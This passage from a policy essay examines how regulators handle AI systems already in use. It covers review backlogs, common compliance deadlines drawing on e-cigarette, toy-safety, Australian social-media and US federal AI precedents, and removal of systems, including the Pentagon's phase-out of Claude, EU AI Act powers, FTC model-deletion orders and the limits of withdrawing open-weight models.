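Deciding what should happen while a system waits for review is harder. If every system must stop until a reviewer approves it, users lose access because the regulator is short of staff. If every system may continue, the provider benefits from delay, as the makers of unreviewed drugs still do. Automatic approval after a fixed time, as under the 1938 drug law, would be worse, because complicated systems would be the most likely to be approved without review.

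A better default would copy the conditions that the EU placed on old medical devices and add one more. The provider would have to submit its evidence by a fixed date or stop supplying the system. While the evidence is under review, existing customers could keep using the system, but the provider couldn't take on new ones. Hospitals that have built their procedures around a triage tool wouldn't lose it because of a review backlog, and the provider would have a commercial reason to answer the reviewers' questions quickly. The rule would be easy to apply to a hosted system, because the provider controls who has an account.

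This default could be unfair to a small provider with a good product, because the provider might go out of business while waiting for a review. The regulator could let such a provider take new customers if it pays for an independent test. The default also wouldn't be strict enough for a system that seems to be causing serious harm, so the regulator would need a separate power to suspend such a system immediately. FDA had this kind of power for drugs that posed an imminent hazard, although the *Veneman* court thought FDA might have been too cautious in using it.

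The order of review matters as much as the default. The FDA began with the drugs that the panels had rated ineffective, which were also the easiest to remove. This produced early successes in court, but the drugs that are easiest to remove aren't always the most harmful. REACH started with the highest-volume chemicals and some of the most hazardous ones, which a regulator can identify without much study.

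Suppose a regulator has 1,000 AI systems to review. A hundred of them each do 50 units of avoidable harm a year, and the other 900 each do one unit, for a total of 5,900. If the regulator reviews 100 systems at random and corrects the problems it finds, it removes about 590 units a year. If it can pick out the worst hundred, it removes 5,000. Even if only half of the hundred it picks are among the worst, it removes 2,550, over four times as much as with a random selection. The regulator therefore doesn't need precise knowledge to set priorities. A short questionnaire about what a system decides, for how many people, and whether a person checks the result would probably be enough to start.

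### A queue that never clears

Suppose the same regulator can complete 100 reviews a year and 150 new systems arrive each year. The queue then grows by 50 systems a year. After ten years the regulator has completed 1,000 reviews, as many as there were systems at the start, but 1,500 systems are waiting.

| Reviews a year | Waiting after 5 years | Waiting after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
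| 150 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 250 | 500 | 0 |
| 350 | 0 | 0 |

Each year, the regulator must review all new arrivals plus an equal share of the backlog. To clear the backlog in five years, it needs to complete 150 + 1,000/5 = 350 reviews a year. If one person can complete four reviews a year, it needs 88 reviewers instead of 25. Once the backlog is gone, 38 would be enough.

A regulator may be reluctant to hire 50 people it won't need in five years, but it can bring in outside experts temporarily. The drug panels used 180 of them for about three years and finished their part of the work long before FDA did. The devices regulation depended on permanent private reviewers, who took much longer to qualify than legislators had expected. FDA's experience also suggests that a regulator needs lawyers and hearing officers as well as technical reviewers, or the backlog will move from expert review to the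 next stage.

If the regulator can do only 100 reviews a year, the order of the queue also determines whether existing systems are reviewed at all. If new systems can't go on sale until they pass, their providers will press for quick decisions, and 150 of them can use up all the reviewers' time. Existing systems would then stay in use without review, which in practice exempts them. If the regulator reviews the 1,000 existing systems first, it finishes in ten years, and the average system waits five. If a third of them fail, as the drugs did, about 333 bad systems would stay in use for an average of five years.

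Grouping similar systems can save a lot of work. Suppose the 1,000 systems run on 40 underlying models, and half of each review concerns the model while the other half concerns its use. If the regulator examined each model only once, the backlog would take the work of 520 full reviews instead of 1,000. If the 150 new systems a year used 10 new models, they would take the work of 80 reviews. A regulator that can do 100 reviews a year would have 20 left for the backlog and would clear it in 26 years. That is still too long, but the backlog would no longer grow, and doubling the staff would shorten the wait to less than five years.

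Some systems will go out of use before the regulator reviews them. If a third of those waiting retire each year, the original queue of 1,000 shrinks towards about 150 even with only 100 reviews a year. But nearly 300 systems would retire unreviewed in the first year, about three times as many as the regulator would review. The regulator might therefore skip systems due to retire soon, as long as the provider commits to a retirement date.

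The FDA could review a drug once because its ingredients stayed the same, but AI systems are updated frequently. If 1,000 AI systems each change their underlying model every 18 months and every change requires a full review, the regulator would face about 667 reviews a year, even with no new products. It would have to limit repeat reviews to what has changed, or let providers test routine updates against a standard set of cases and inspect a sample of the results itself.

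If a legislature won't pay for enough reviewers even after these savings, it should send them fewer systems. Individual review makes sense for a triage tool, because judging one requires clinical evidence and knowledge of how nurses use it. It wastes experts' time on requirements that a provider can plainly meet or fail, such as keeping a log or telling users that they are talking to a machine.

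## Setting one deadline for everything in use

A regulator can apply simple requirements, such as keeping a log, to every existing system from the same date. Legislators also set common deadlines for harder requirements, usually because they want old products to meet a new standard but don't want to cut users off immediately.

A common deadline has four parts:

- Notice is the announcement of what the rule requires and from when. It has to reach deployers as well as providers.
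- Time to comply is the period between the announcement and the date.
- Evidence due is what each company must submit or publish by the date. It may be just an application, or it may be proof that the product already meets the standard.
- The default is what happens to a product if the company misses the date, such as a fine or a ban on sales.

Companies will prepare only if they expect the regulator to enforce the date. Suppose compliance costs a provider 30, and losing the right to sell would cost it 50. The provider expects to save money by complying only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 60%. If most of its competitors aren't ready, enforcement would cut off a large share of users, so the regulator will probably postpone the date. A provider that expects its competitors to be late has a reason to be late too.

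### E-cigarettes in the United States

A 2009 law required companies to get FDA approval for any tobacco product that was not on the American market on 15 February 2007. The law didn't cover e-cigarettes until FDA issued a rule extending it to them, which took effect on 8 August 2016. Hardly any e-cigarette then on sale dated from before the 2007 cut-off, so almost all of them were suddenly on the market illegally. FDA let companies keep selling them while they prepared applications, but the due date kept changing:

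| Decision | Applications due |
| --- | --- |
| FDA's 2016 rule | August 2018 |
| FDA's 2017 guidance | August 2022 |
| Court order, 2019 | May 2020 |
| Pandemic extension, 2020 | September 2020 |

The 2017 guidance also let products stay on sale for as long as FDA took to review them. Health groups sued in 2018, and Judge Paul Grimm ruled the next year that FDA had exceeded its authority by allowing sales before companies had applied, according to *Academy Reacts to Latest FDA E-cigarette Policy Delay*, a statement from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Convenience Store News reported that FDA proposed a deadline ten months away, while the health groups wanted 120 days. Grimm chose ten months. He thought a fixed date was necessary because the record showed "purposeful avoidance by the industry", a phrase later quoted by the American Lung Association, one of the groups that sued.

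Many teenagers took up vaping during the delay. The government's National Youth Tobacco Survey asks high-school students whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past month:

| Year | High-school students who had vaped in the past month |
| --- | --- |
| 2011 | 1.5% |
| 2016 | 11.3% |
| 2018 | 20.8% |
| 2019 | 27.5% |
| 2020 | 19.6% |
| 2022 | 14.1% |
| 2024 | 7.8% |

Use peaked the year after applications were originally due. By early 2020, months before the final deadline, it had fallen by more than a quarter, so the deadline probably had little to do with that drop. By then Juul, the leading brand, had stopped selling most of its flavours, and Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. The refusals that followed the deadline may have contributed to the later decline.

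By September 2020, companies had applied to sell more than 6.5 million products, about 4.5 million of them from one company. The number was so high partly because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size needed its own approval. A company that applied on time could generally keep selling for up to another year unless FDA turned it down sooner, as Tobacco Reporter's *Court Extends Deadline for Premarket Applications* explains. This encouraged companies to submit even weak applications.

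The FDA rejected the 4.5 million applications because they were incomplete. By September 2021 it had also refused about 946,000 flavoured products, approved no e-cigarettes, and postponed its decision on Juul. It refused Juul in 2022 but approved it in July 2025, bringing the number of authorised e-cigarette products to 39. Juul stayed on sale for almost all of that time.

### What applicants had to prove

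To approve an e-cigarette, FDA must weigh the smokers who might switch to it against the young people who might start using it. It refused most flavoured products because their makers had not shown that the flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. Two small companies that made flavoured liquids argued that FDA had changed the test after they applied. FDA had suggested in earlier guidance that they might not need long-term studies, but then faulted them for having neither a randomised trial nor a study that followed users over time.

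A federal appeals court agreed with the companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), because FDA had never promised in its guidance that any particular kind of evidence would be enough. FDA had changed course on one point. It had told companies that their plans for keeping products away from young people would be critical, and then didn't read them. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this mattered.

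The dispute arose partly because FDA published its final rule on what an application must contain in October 2021, more than a year after applications were due. The law therefore protected companies only to the extent that FDA had made them a promise, and FDA had been careful not to make one. A regulator that wants good evidence by a fixed date should first publish the test that the evidence must meet.

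In August 2026 a US appeals court overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products, ruling that FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard amounting to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*, 2026). FDA had by then become more lenient. In May it authorised four flavoured products, including two in flavours other than tobacco and menthol (ACS CAN, *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress*, 2026, a statement from a cancer charity's lobbying arm). An FDA memo found that the fruit-flavoured products were not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones (ABC News, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, 2026). Companies refused in 2021 for lack of evidence on that comparison may well feel unfairly treated.

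### The illegal market

Grimm's deadline covered only products on the market in August 2016. Products launched later needed approval before their first sale, but many companies sold them without it. By mid-2023 American retailers were selling more than 9,000 different e-cigarette devices, most of them disposables that FDA had never authorised. The *Revised Remedial Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2022) let FDA decide whether to act against products without an application, and FDA struggled to stop small importers that could change a brand name within weeks.

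Other companies changed the product to escape the rule. The 2009 law covered nicotine from tobacco, so in 2021 Puff Bar, a brand popular with teenagers, said it had switched to nicotine made in a laboratory. Congress extended the law to synthetic nicotine in March 2022 and gave companies until May to apply. FDA received applications for about a million products.

Burr (2026), in *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*, puts the illicit share of the American e-cigarette market at an estimated 86%. Burr is a former senator for North Carolina, a major tobacco state, and wants the FDA to approve more products. Counts of this market are uncertain because many sales are online or in vape shops that don't share sales data. But even if the true share is much lower, most of the market may still be illegal six years after the deadline.

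Burr blames slow approvals, which leave smokers with few legal products to choose from. Health groups have mostly blamed weak enforcement. Both explanations are plausible, and the two problems can reinforce each other, because many refusals create demand for illegal products that a small enforcement staff can't suppress. Teenage vaping fell anyway. Writing for a libertarian think tank, Bentley argues in *Flavored vapes and pouches are abundant. Youth use is near record lows* (2026) that the decline makes flavour bans unnecessary. The trend shows that youth use can fall while illegal products are plentiful, but not how much further it would have fallen without them.

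### Lead in children's products

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys because of lead paint. Congress responded in August 2008 with a law that limited lead in children's products to 600 parts per million from 10 February 2009, 300 from August 2009 and 100 from August 2011. The limits applied to any children's product on sale, whenever it was made. Shops therefore had six months to sell or test stock that had been legal when they bought it.

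The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the law, told sellers that a separate ban on certain plastic softeners didn't apply to existing stock. A federal court disagreed on 5 February 2009, five days before the ban began.

The main problem for small sellers was the cost of finding out whether their goods complied. If testing one toy design costs $500, a manufacturer that makes 50,000 copies pays one cent per toy, but a workshop that makes 50 pays $10. Charity shops were even worse off, because almost every item they sell is different. Many removed children's goods from their shelves, and the Salvation Army expected to lose about $100 million. Mattel, whose toys had featured in the 2007 recalls, got permission to do the required testing in its own laboratories.

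The limits also covered parts that no child was likely to swallow. Dealers stopped selling children's motorbikes and quad bikes because some metal parts contained lead. The commission suspended enforcement for these vehicles in 2009, partly because it worried that children would instead ride adult ones, which are more likely to kill them. It also postponed most testing requirements, although selling a product above the lead limit remained illegal.

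Congress corrected the law in August 2011, two days before the lead limit of 100 parts per million was due to take effect. The House passed the correction by 421 votes to 2. It kept the strict standard for new toys, but the new limit would apply only to products made after it took effect. The correction exempted most second-hand goods and children's off-road vehicles from the lead limits. It also reduced testing for companies with sales of up to $1 million a year, on any product of which they made no more than 7,500 units.

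If a shop takes a year to sell its stock, a six-month deadline leaves about half of it unsold. A deadline based on the date of manufacture avoids this loss, but it lets shops keep selling the most dangerous old toys. Congress could have banned those immediately and given sellers longer to clear the rest. Hosted AI systems have no stock to clear. AI toys can sit unsold in a warehouse, but their makers can often correct the software when the buyer first connects the toy to the internet.

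### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to stop children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 for both existing and new accounts. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to find and remove accounts held by under-16s or face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but the law doesn't punish children or their parents.

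Exempting existing accounts would have weakened the law for years, because a 13-year-old who already had an account could have kept it until turning 16. The year between the vote and the start date gave platforms time to choose how to check ages, but some users got only about two weeks' notice. Meta began telling teenagers in late November that they would lose access to Instagram and Facebook, and it let them download their photos and messages before it removed their accounts.

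In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, which means many of them must have had several accounts, and some of the accounts were probably inactive. The total is good evidence that the platforms acted, but much weaker evidence of how many children stopped using social media.

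Journalists quickly found teenagers who had got past the checks. Some passed a face scan that overestimated their age, and others used a parent's face or had given a false date of birth years earlier. Downloads of lesser-known apps rose before the ban. Children can also watch videos on some platforms without an account, which the law allows.

Even so, the Australian deadline held, while FDA's deadline for e-cigarettes did not. One reason is that the Australian regulator initially had to deal with only ten platforms, all run by large companies it could identify and fine. Regulating hosted chatbots would be similar, but regulating everyone who uses an open-weight model would be more like FDA's task.

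### AI in US federal agencies

The US government has twice set a common deadline for its own AI, both times through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) required agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety by 1 December 2024, or stop using it. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which covers new and existing AI and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply.

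M-25-21 applies its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services. For each such use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop it;
- monitor its performance;
- train the staff who operate it;
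- provide human oversight;
- let people appeal where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

An agency must "safely discontinue" any use that doesn't comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer has certified them.

After the deadline, the government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results:

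| Agency | Position after the deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the required fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for the other two uses |
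| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; another still fell short |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs did the most work, and its 90 uses include tools for reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams. Some of the reclassification was probably justified. Energy's two uses were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which is unlikely to be the main basis for many decisions about people's rights. But the survey could establish only what agencies had written about their systems, not how well the safeguards worked.

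The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had retired four uses, including a tool that had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. The department had also moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, from deployment back to a pilot and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. Customs officials reclassified an identity app for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguards they had previously listed for it.

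The update also showed that immigration officers had been using an AI translation tool for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact AI when it compiled its inventory. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that in September the agency's inspector general identified an unlisted pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans and judged it high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the tool might flag people's loans as fraudulent. M-25-21 presumes that AI for detecting fraud against government services is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the agency's decisions.

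### Signs that a deadline is failing

A postponement can be reasonable. The pandemic extension for e-cigarettes had a clear cause and lasted four months. Young's memo let agencies request up to one extra year for a particular use, but only if they explained why they needed it, described their temporary safeguards and submitted a plan for complying. OMB could not renew the extension. FDA's 2017 postponement was much worse, because FDA gave a whole industry four more years without requiring anything in return.

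Relabelling is harder to detect, because a falling number of risky systems can look like success. High-impact uses made up 12% of the roughly 3,600 uses in the government's 2025 inventory, down from about 16% in the nearest equivalent categories a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for AI that they presumed to be high-impact but decided was not. Adding those back would raise the share to about 15%. Much of the remaining gap comes from NASA, which added about 400 uses, mostly for research, to its list.

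M-25-21 also made it easier to take a use out of the risky category. Under Young's memo, only an agency's chief AI officer could do this. The officer had to document a risk assessment first and tell OMB within 30 days. Now another official can do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision only if it asks. The agency must still publish a summary with its reasons, so the unexplained change to the travellers' app is troubling.

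In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used in hiring, including AI that evaluates applicants, is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that AI is not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result (Alder 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that an AI recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job even if a person makes the final decision. The objection seems right, particularly if the official has 300 applications to read and an AI summary of each.

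A regulator can make relabelling visible by fixing a list of existing systems when it announces the deadline. Each organisation would then have to report whether each listed system is compliant, retired or reclassified, and an outside official would have to approve any reclassification. By that measure, Veterans Affairs brought 90 of its 94 deployed uses into compliance on paper, while Energy brought neither of its two.

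Waivers were rare in April, when FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention them. One of the few in use was at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. M-25-21 limits them to particular requirements for a particular use, and agencies must recertify them every year. By contrast, a Homeland Security directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). The waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but it has no expiry date, and the department doesn't have to tell Congress or the public.

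Organisations can also complete the paperwork without changing how they work. An Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position could still record that a person reviews every decision. An auditor could test that claim by checking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the AI. A reviewer who approves 400 recommendations a day has little more than a minute for each.

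An illegal market doesn't appear in inventories. If an agency withdraws a chatbot that fails the deadline, employees may paste the same documents into a personal account, where nobody monitors the result. Official figures would then show full compliance even though the risk had increased. The regulator should therefore ask users what they do after the deadline, for example through anonymous surveys like those the government used to ask teenagers about e-cigarettes.

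## Taking a system out of use

A government may decide to remove a system that fails its review, misses its deadline or turns out to be dangerous. An order to withdraw or recall a product is hard to enforce when millions of people want to keep it.

### Saccharin and TikTok

In March 1977 the FDA announced it would ban saccharin because Canadian researchers had found bladder tumours in rats that ate large amounts of it. A person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. But under a 1958 law known as the Delaney clause, no food additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in animals, so the agency had almost no discretion.

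Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, so diabetics and dieters had nothing to switch to, and many protested to Congress. In November Congress suspended the ban for 18 months, ordered more research and required a warning label. It kept renewing the suspension, and FDA dropped its proposal in 1991. Researchers had meanwhile found that the tumours came from a process in rats that doesn't occur in people, and Congress abolished the label in 2000.

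The protesters turned out to be right, but they couldn't have known this in 1977, and they would probably have protested just as loudly if saccharin had been dangerous. The FDA's 1969 ban on another sweetener, cyclamate, had met much less resistance, probably because people could switch to saccharin.

TikTok's users had other places to watch short videos. In April 2024 Congress ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business by 19 January 2025. If ByteDance didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app or face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

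TikTok stopped working in the United States on the night of 18 January and returned within a day, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020 but now credited it with winning him young voters. He postponed enforcement repeatedly for a year, although the law allowed only one extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was under way. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%.

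The law did produce a change of ownership, so the threat of a ban had some value. But although the law passed with large majorities and a unanimous court upheld it, it didn't keep the app off Americans' phones for more than a day. Other video apps could replace TikTok for viewers, but not for people who had built a following there. Some users also defeated the law's purpose by moving to another Chinese app. By one report, 700,000 people joined Xiaohongshu in two days as the deadline approached.

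### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon has since removed Anthropic's Claude, an AI model that was widely used across the organisation. Claude was the first model the Pentagon approved for its classified networks, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to restrict military operations.

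Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told most federal agencies to immediately stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase out those already in its platforms, as PBS reported. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon later narrowed this to a ban on using Anthropic's products in defence work.

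The Pentagon used Claude mainly to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports, according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describes it as a chatbot that sat on top of existing software and couldn't launch a weapon. Developers also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build prompts and workflows inside Maven, an intelligence analysis and targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. Palantir would therefore have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace the model, Air Force Times (2026) reported.

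Officials disagreed about how hard the removal would be. Before the order, one told Axios that disentangling Claude would be "an enormous pain" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Afterwards, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, predicted minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk. Joe Saunders, head of a defence contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

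Some staff deliberately worked slowly on replacing Claude because they were still using it to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the six months ran out. Others complied, though this made their work harder. An official told Air Force Times that people were searching large datasets by hand in Excel, a task they had previously given to Claude.

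Companies that depended on military contracts moved faster than Pentagon employees. Within days, ten start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and begun to replace it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These companies had much more to lose from disobeying than an employee who was slow to switch.

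**The moving deadline.** Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April moved it to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the April order reached contractors slowly. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, 98 days into the 180, although some had heard earlier.

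The laboratory gave contractors until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. Even reporting was difficult, because a buyer may not know which model an application uses.

On 20 October, the Spanish news report *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) said that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. The removal had taken less than eight months.

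**The replacements.** On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either.

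Michael was responsible for the change and had reason to describe it favourably. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, not the models on it. The platform didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. Neither comment measures what the military lost during the switch.

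The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one as unlawful retaliation, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that restrictions built into a model could make a military operation fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

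Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could keep the models it has now, since Lin said it is free to choose.

The Pentagon, a determined customer, replaced a deeply embedded model in months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, but security approval, rebuilding and retraining took up most of the time. The Pentagon finished sooner than Saunders estimated, possibly in part because it rushed the security reviews, which would have added a risk that outsiders can't see.

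Kahn also warns that staff may miss a new model's mistakes. Those who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to check, but a new model makes different mistakes, and they may keep looking for the old ones.

A regulator would rarely have the Pentagon's advantages. The Pentagon could give orders to the people who used Claude, and it was removing one supplier when several others wanted the work. If a safety rule removed every leading model at once, users would have nothing to switch to. Michael himself called it a mistake to have relied on a single model.

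### Legal powers to order removal

Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority that has good reason to think an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must examine it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and allows at most 15 working days. Under Article 82, the authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and it sets the deadline itself.

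Fifteen working days is short for some users. The hospital in the earlier example needed 60 days to retrain 24 nurses, so in three weeks it could retrain only eight. An authority that knew this might order a correction first, such as a second check by a nurse, and withdraw a tool only if its provider can't fix it.

It is unclear whether these powers apply to exempt systems. Read literally, the exemption in Article 111 covers the whole Act, so an authority couldn't use Article 79 or 82 against an unchanged hiring tool from November 2027. The authority could reply that the exemption is meant to spare companies the cost of certification, not to protect a tool that is hurting people. This reading seems more sensible, though it fits the wording less naturally.

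The literal reading would also have the odd result of exempting an old hiring tool from Article 79 but not an old image generator, because the exemption covers only high-risk systems and the image generator isn't one. Until a court settles the point, authorities would be safer relying on other laws. Data protection law lets a regulator ban the processing of personal data, and Italy used it against ChatGPT before the AI Act existed. Medical and consumer products also have their own recall rules. The Act's bans on certain practices apply to old systems in any case.

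For general-purpose models, the European Commission holds this power. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined. Before making a request, the Commission may try to agree on binding commitments with the provider. Providers of models released before August 2025 could argue that the Commission must wait until their extra time to comply ends in August 2027.

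### Orders to delete a model

The United States has no general power to withdraw an AI system, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models as a penalty for how they built or used them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The rationale is that a company made to delete only the unlawfully obtained data can keep most of the benefit, because its model has already been trained on that data.

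In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The next year it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after its system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. Rite Aid also had to delete the models it had built from shoppers' images and tell its suppliers to do the same.

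All three companies agreed to these terms in settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose them on an unwilling company. Few outsiders depended on the models. Everalbum, for example, had already closed its photo app.

Deletion would be a much blunter remedy against the model behind a popular chatbot, because it would destroy the whole model even if only 1% of the training data was unlawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over pirated books, the 2025 settlement required the company to pay $1.5 billion and destroy its copies of the books, but did not require it to destroy its models.

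A regulator could instead order the provider to leave the unlawful data out of its next model and delete the old model once the new one is ready. Some hosted models last only about a year and a half, so this might disrupt users very little. The regulator would need to set a deadline, because otherwise the provider could keep the old model indefinitely by saying its replacement wasn't ready. It would also have to check that the provider hadn't trained the new model on the old one's answers, which could carry over much of what the old model had learned.

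### What an order can reach

How completely a government can remove a model depends mostly on who controls the copies:

| | Hosted model | Model embedded in other firms' products | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to act | The provider | Each deployer and software supplier | Everyone who has a copy |
| Shortest realistic time | Minutes | Weeks or months | No date by which it is complete |
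| Main problem | Users lose the service all at once | Nobody has a full list of uses | Copies keep working |
| How to check | The provider's request logs | Inventories and planned outages | Inspections of known users |

OpenAI was able to block ChatGPT in Italy and retire GPT-4o remotely. It could cut off an embedded model the same way, but every product built on the model would fail at once. For an orderly removal, each deployer has to replace the model first, as the Pentagon's contractors had to.

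Regulators cannot practically withdraw model weights that people have already downloaded. A computer that has the file can run the model without contacting the developer. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Developers have already tried to take weights back. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept spreading. In 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from the main public site for AI models. Other users put copies back on the same site.

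A website can recognise a copy of a withdrawn model by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but only if the copy is exact. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and people who download open models routinely retrain, compress and merge them. An order to delete the model also works only if almost everyone obeys it. If 20,000 people have the weights and 99% obey, the other 200 still have working copies, and any one of them can upload the file again.

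Such an order can still be useful. Large websites and cloud companies would stop offering the model, and most businesses would stop using it, because they can be inspected and fined. This may be enough if the harm comes from ordinary commercial use, such as unfair screening of job applicants, but it isn't enough if the danger comes from a few people who intend to break the law. The first kind of harm will lessen over time even without an order, because businesses will move to better models. But an old model that can help someone make a weapon will remain as capable as it was.

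### A ban that might cover today's models

Legislators can also order a withdrawal without fully intending to. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and AI with any of a list of "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for it. The bill has not become law.

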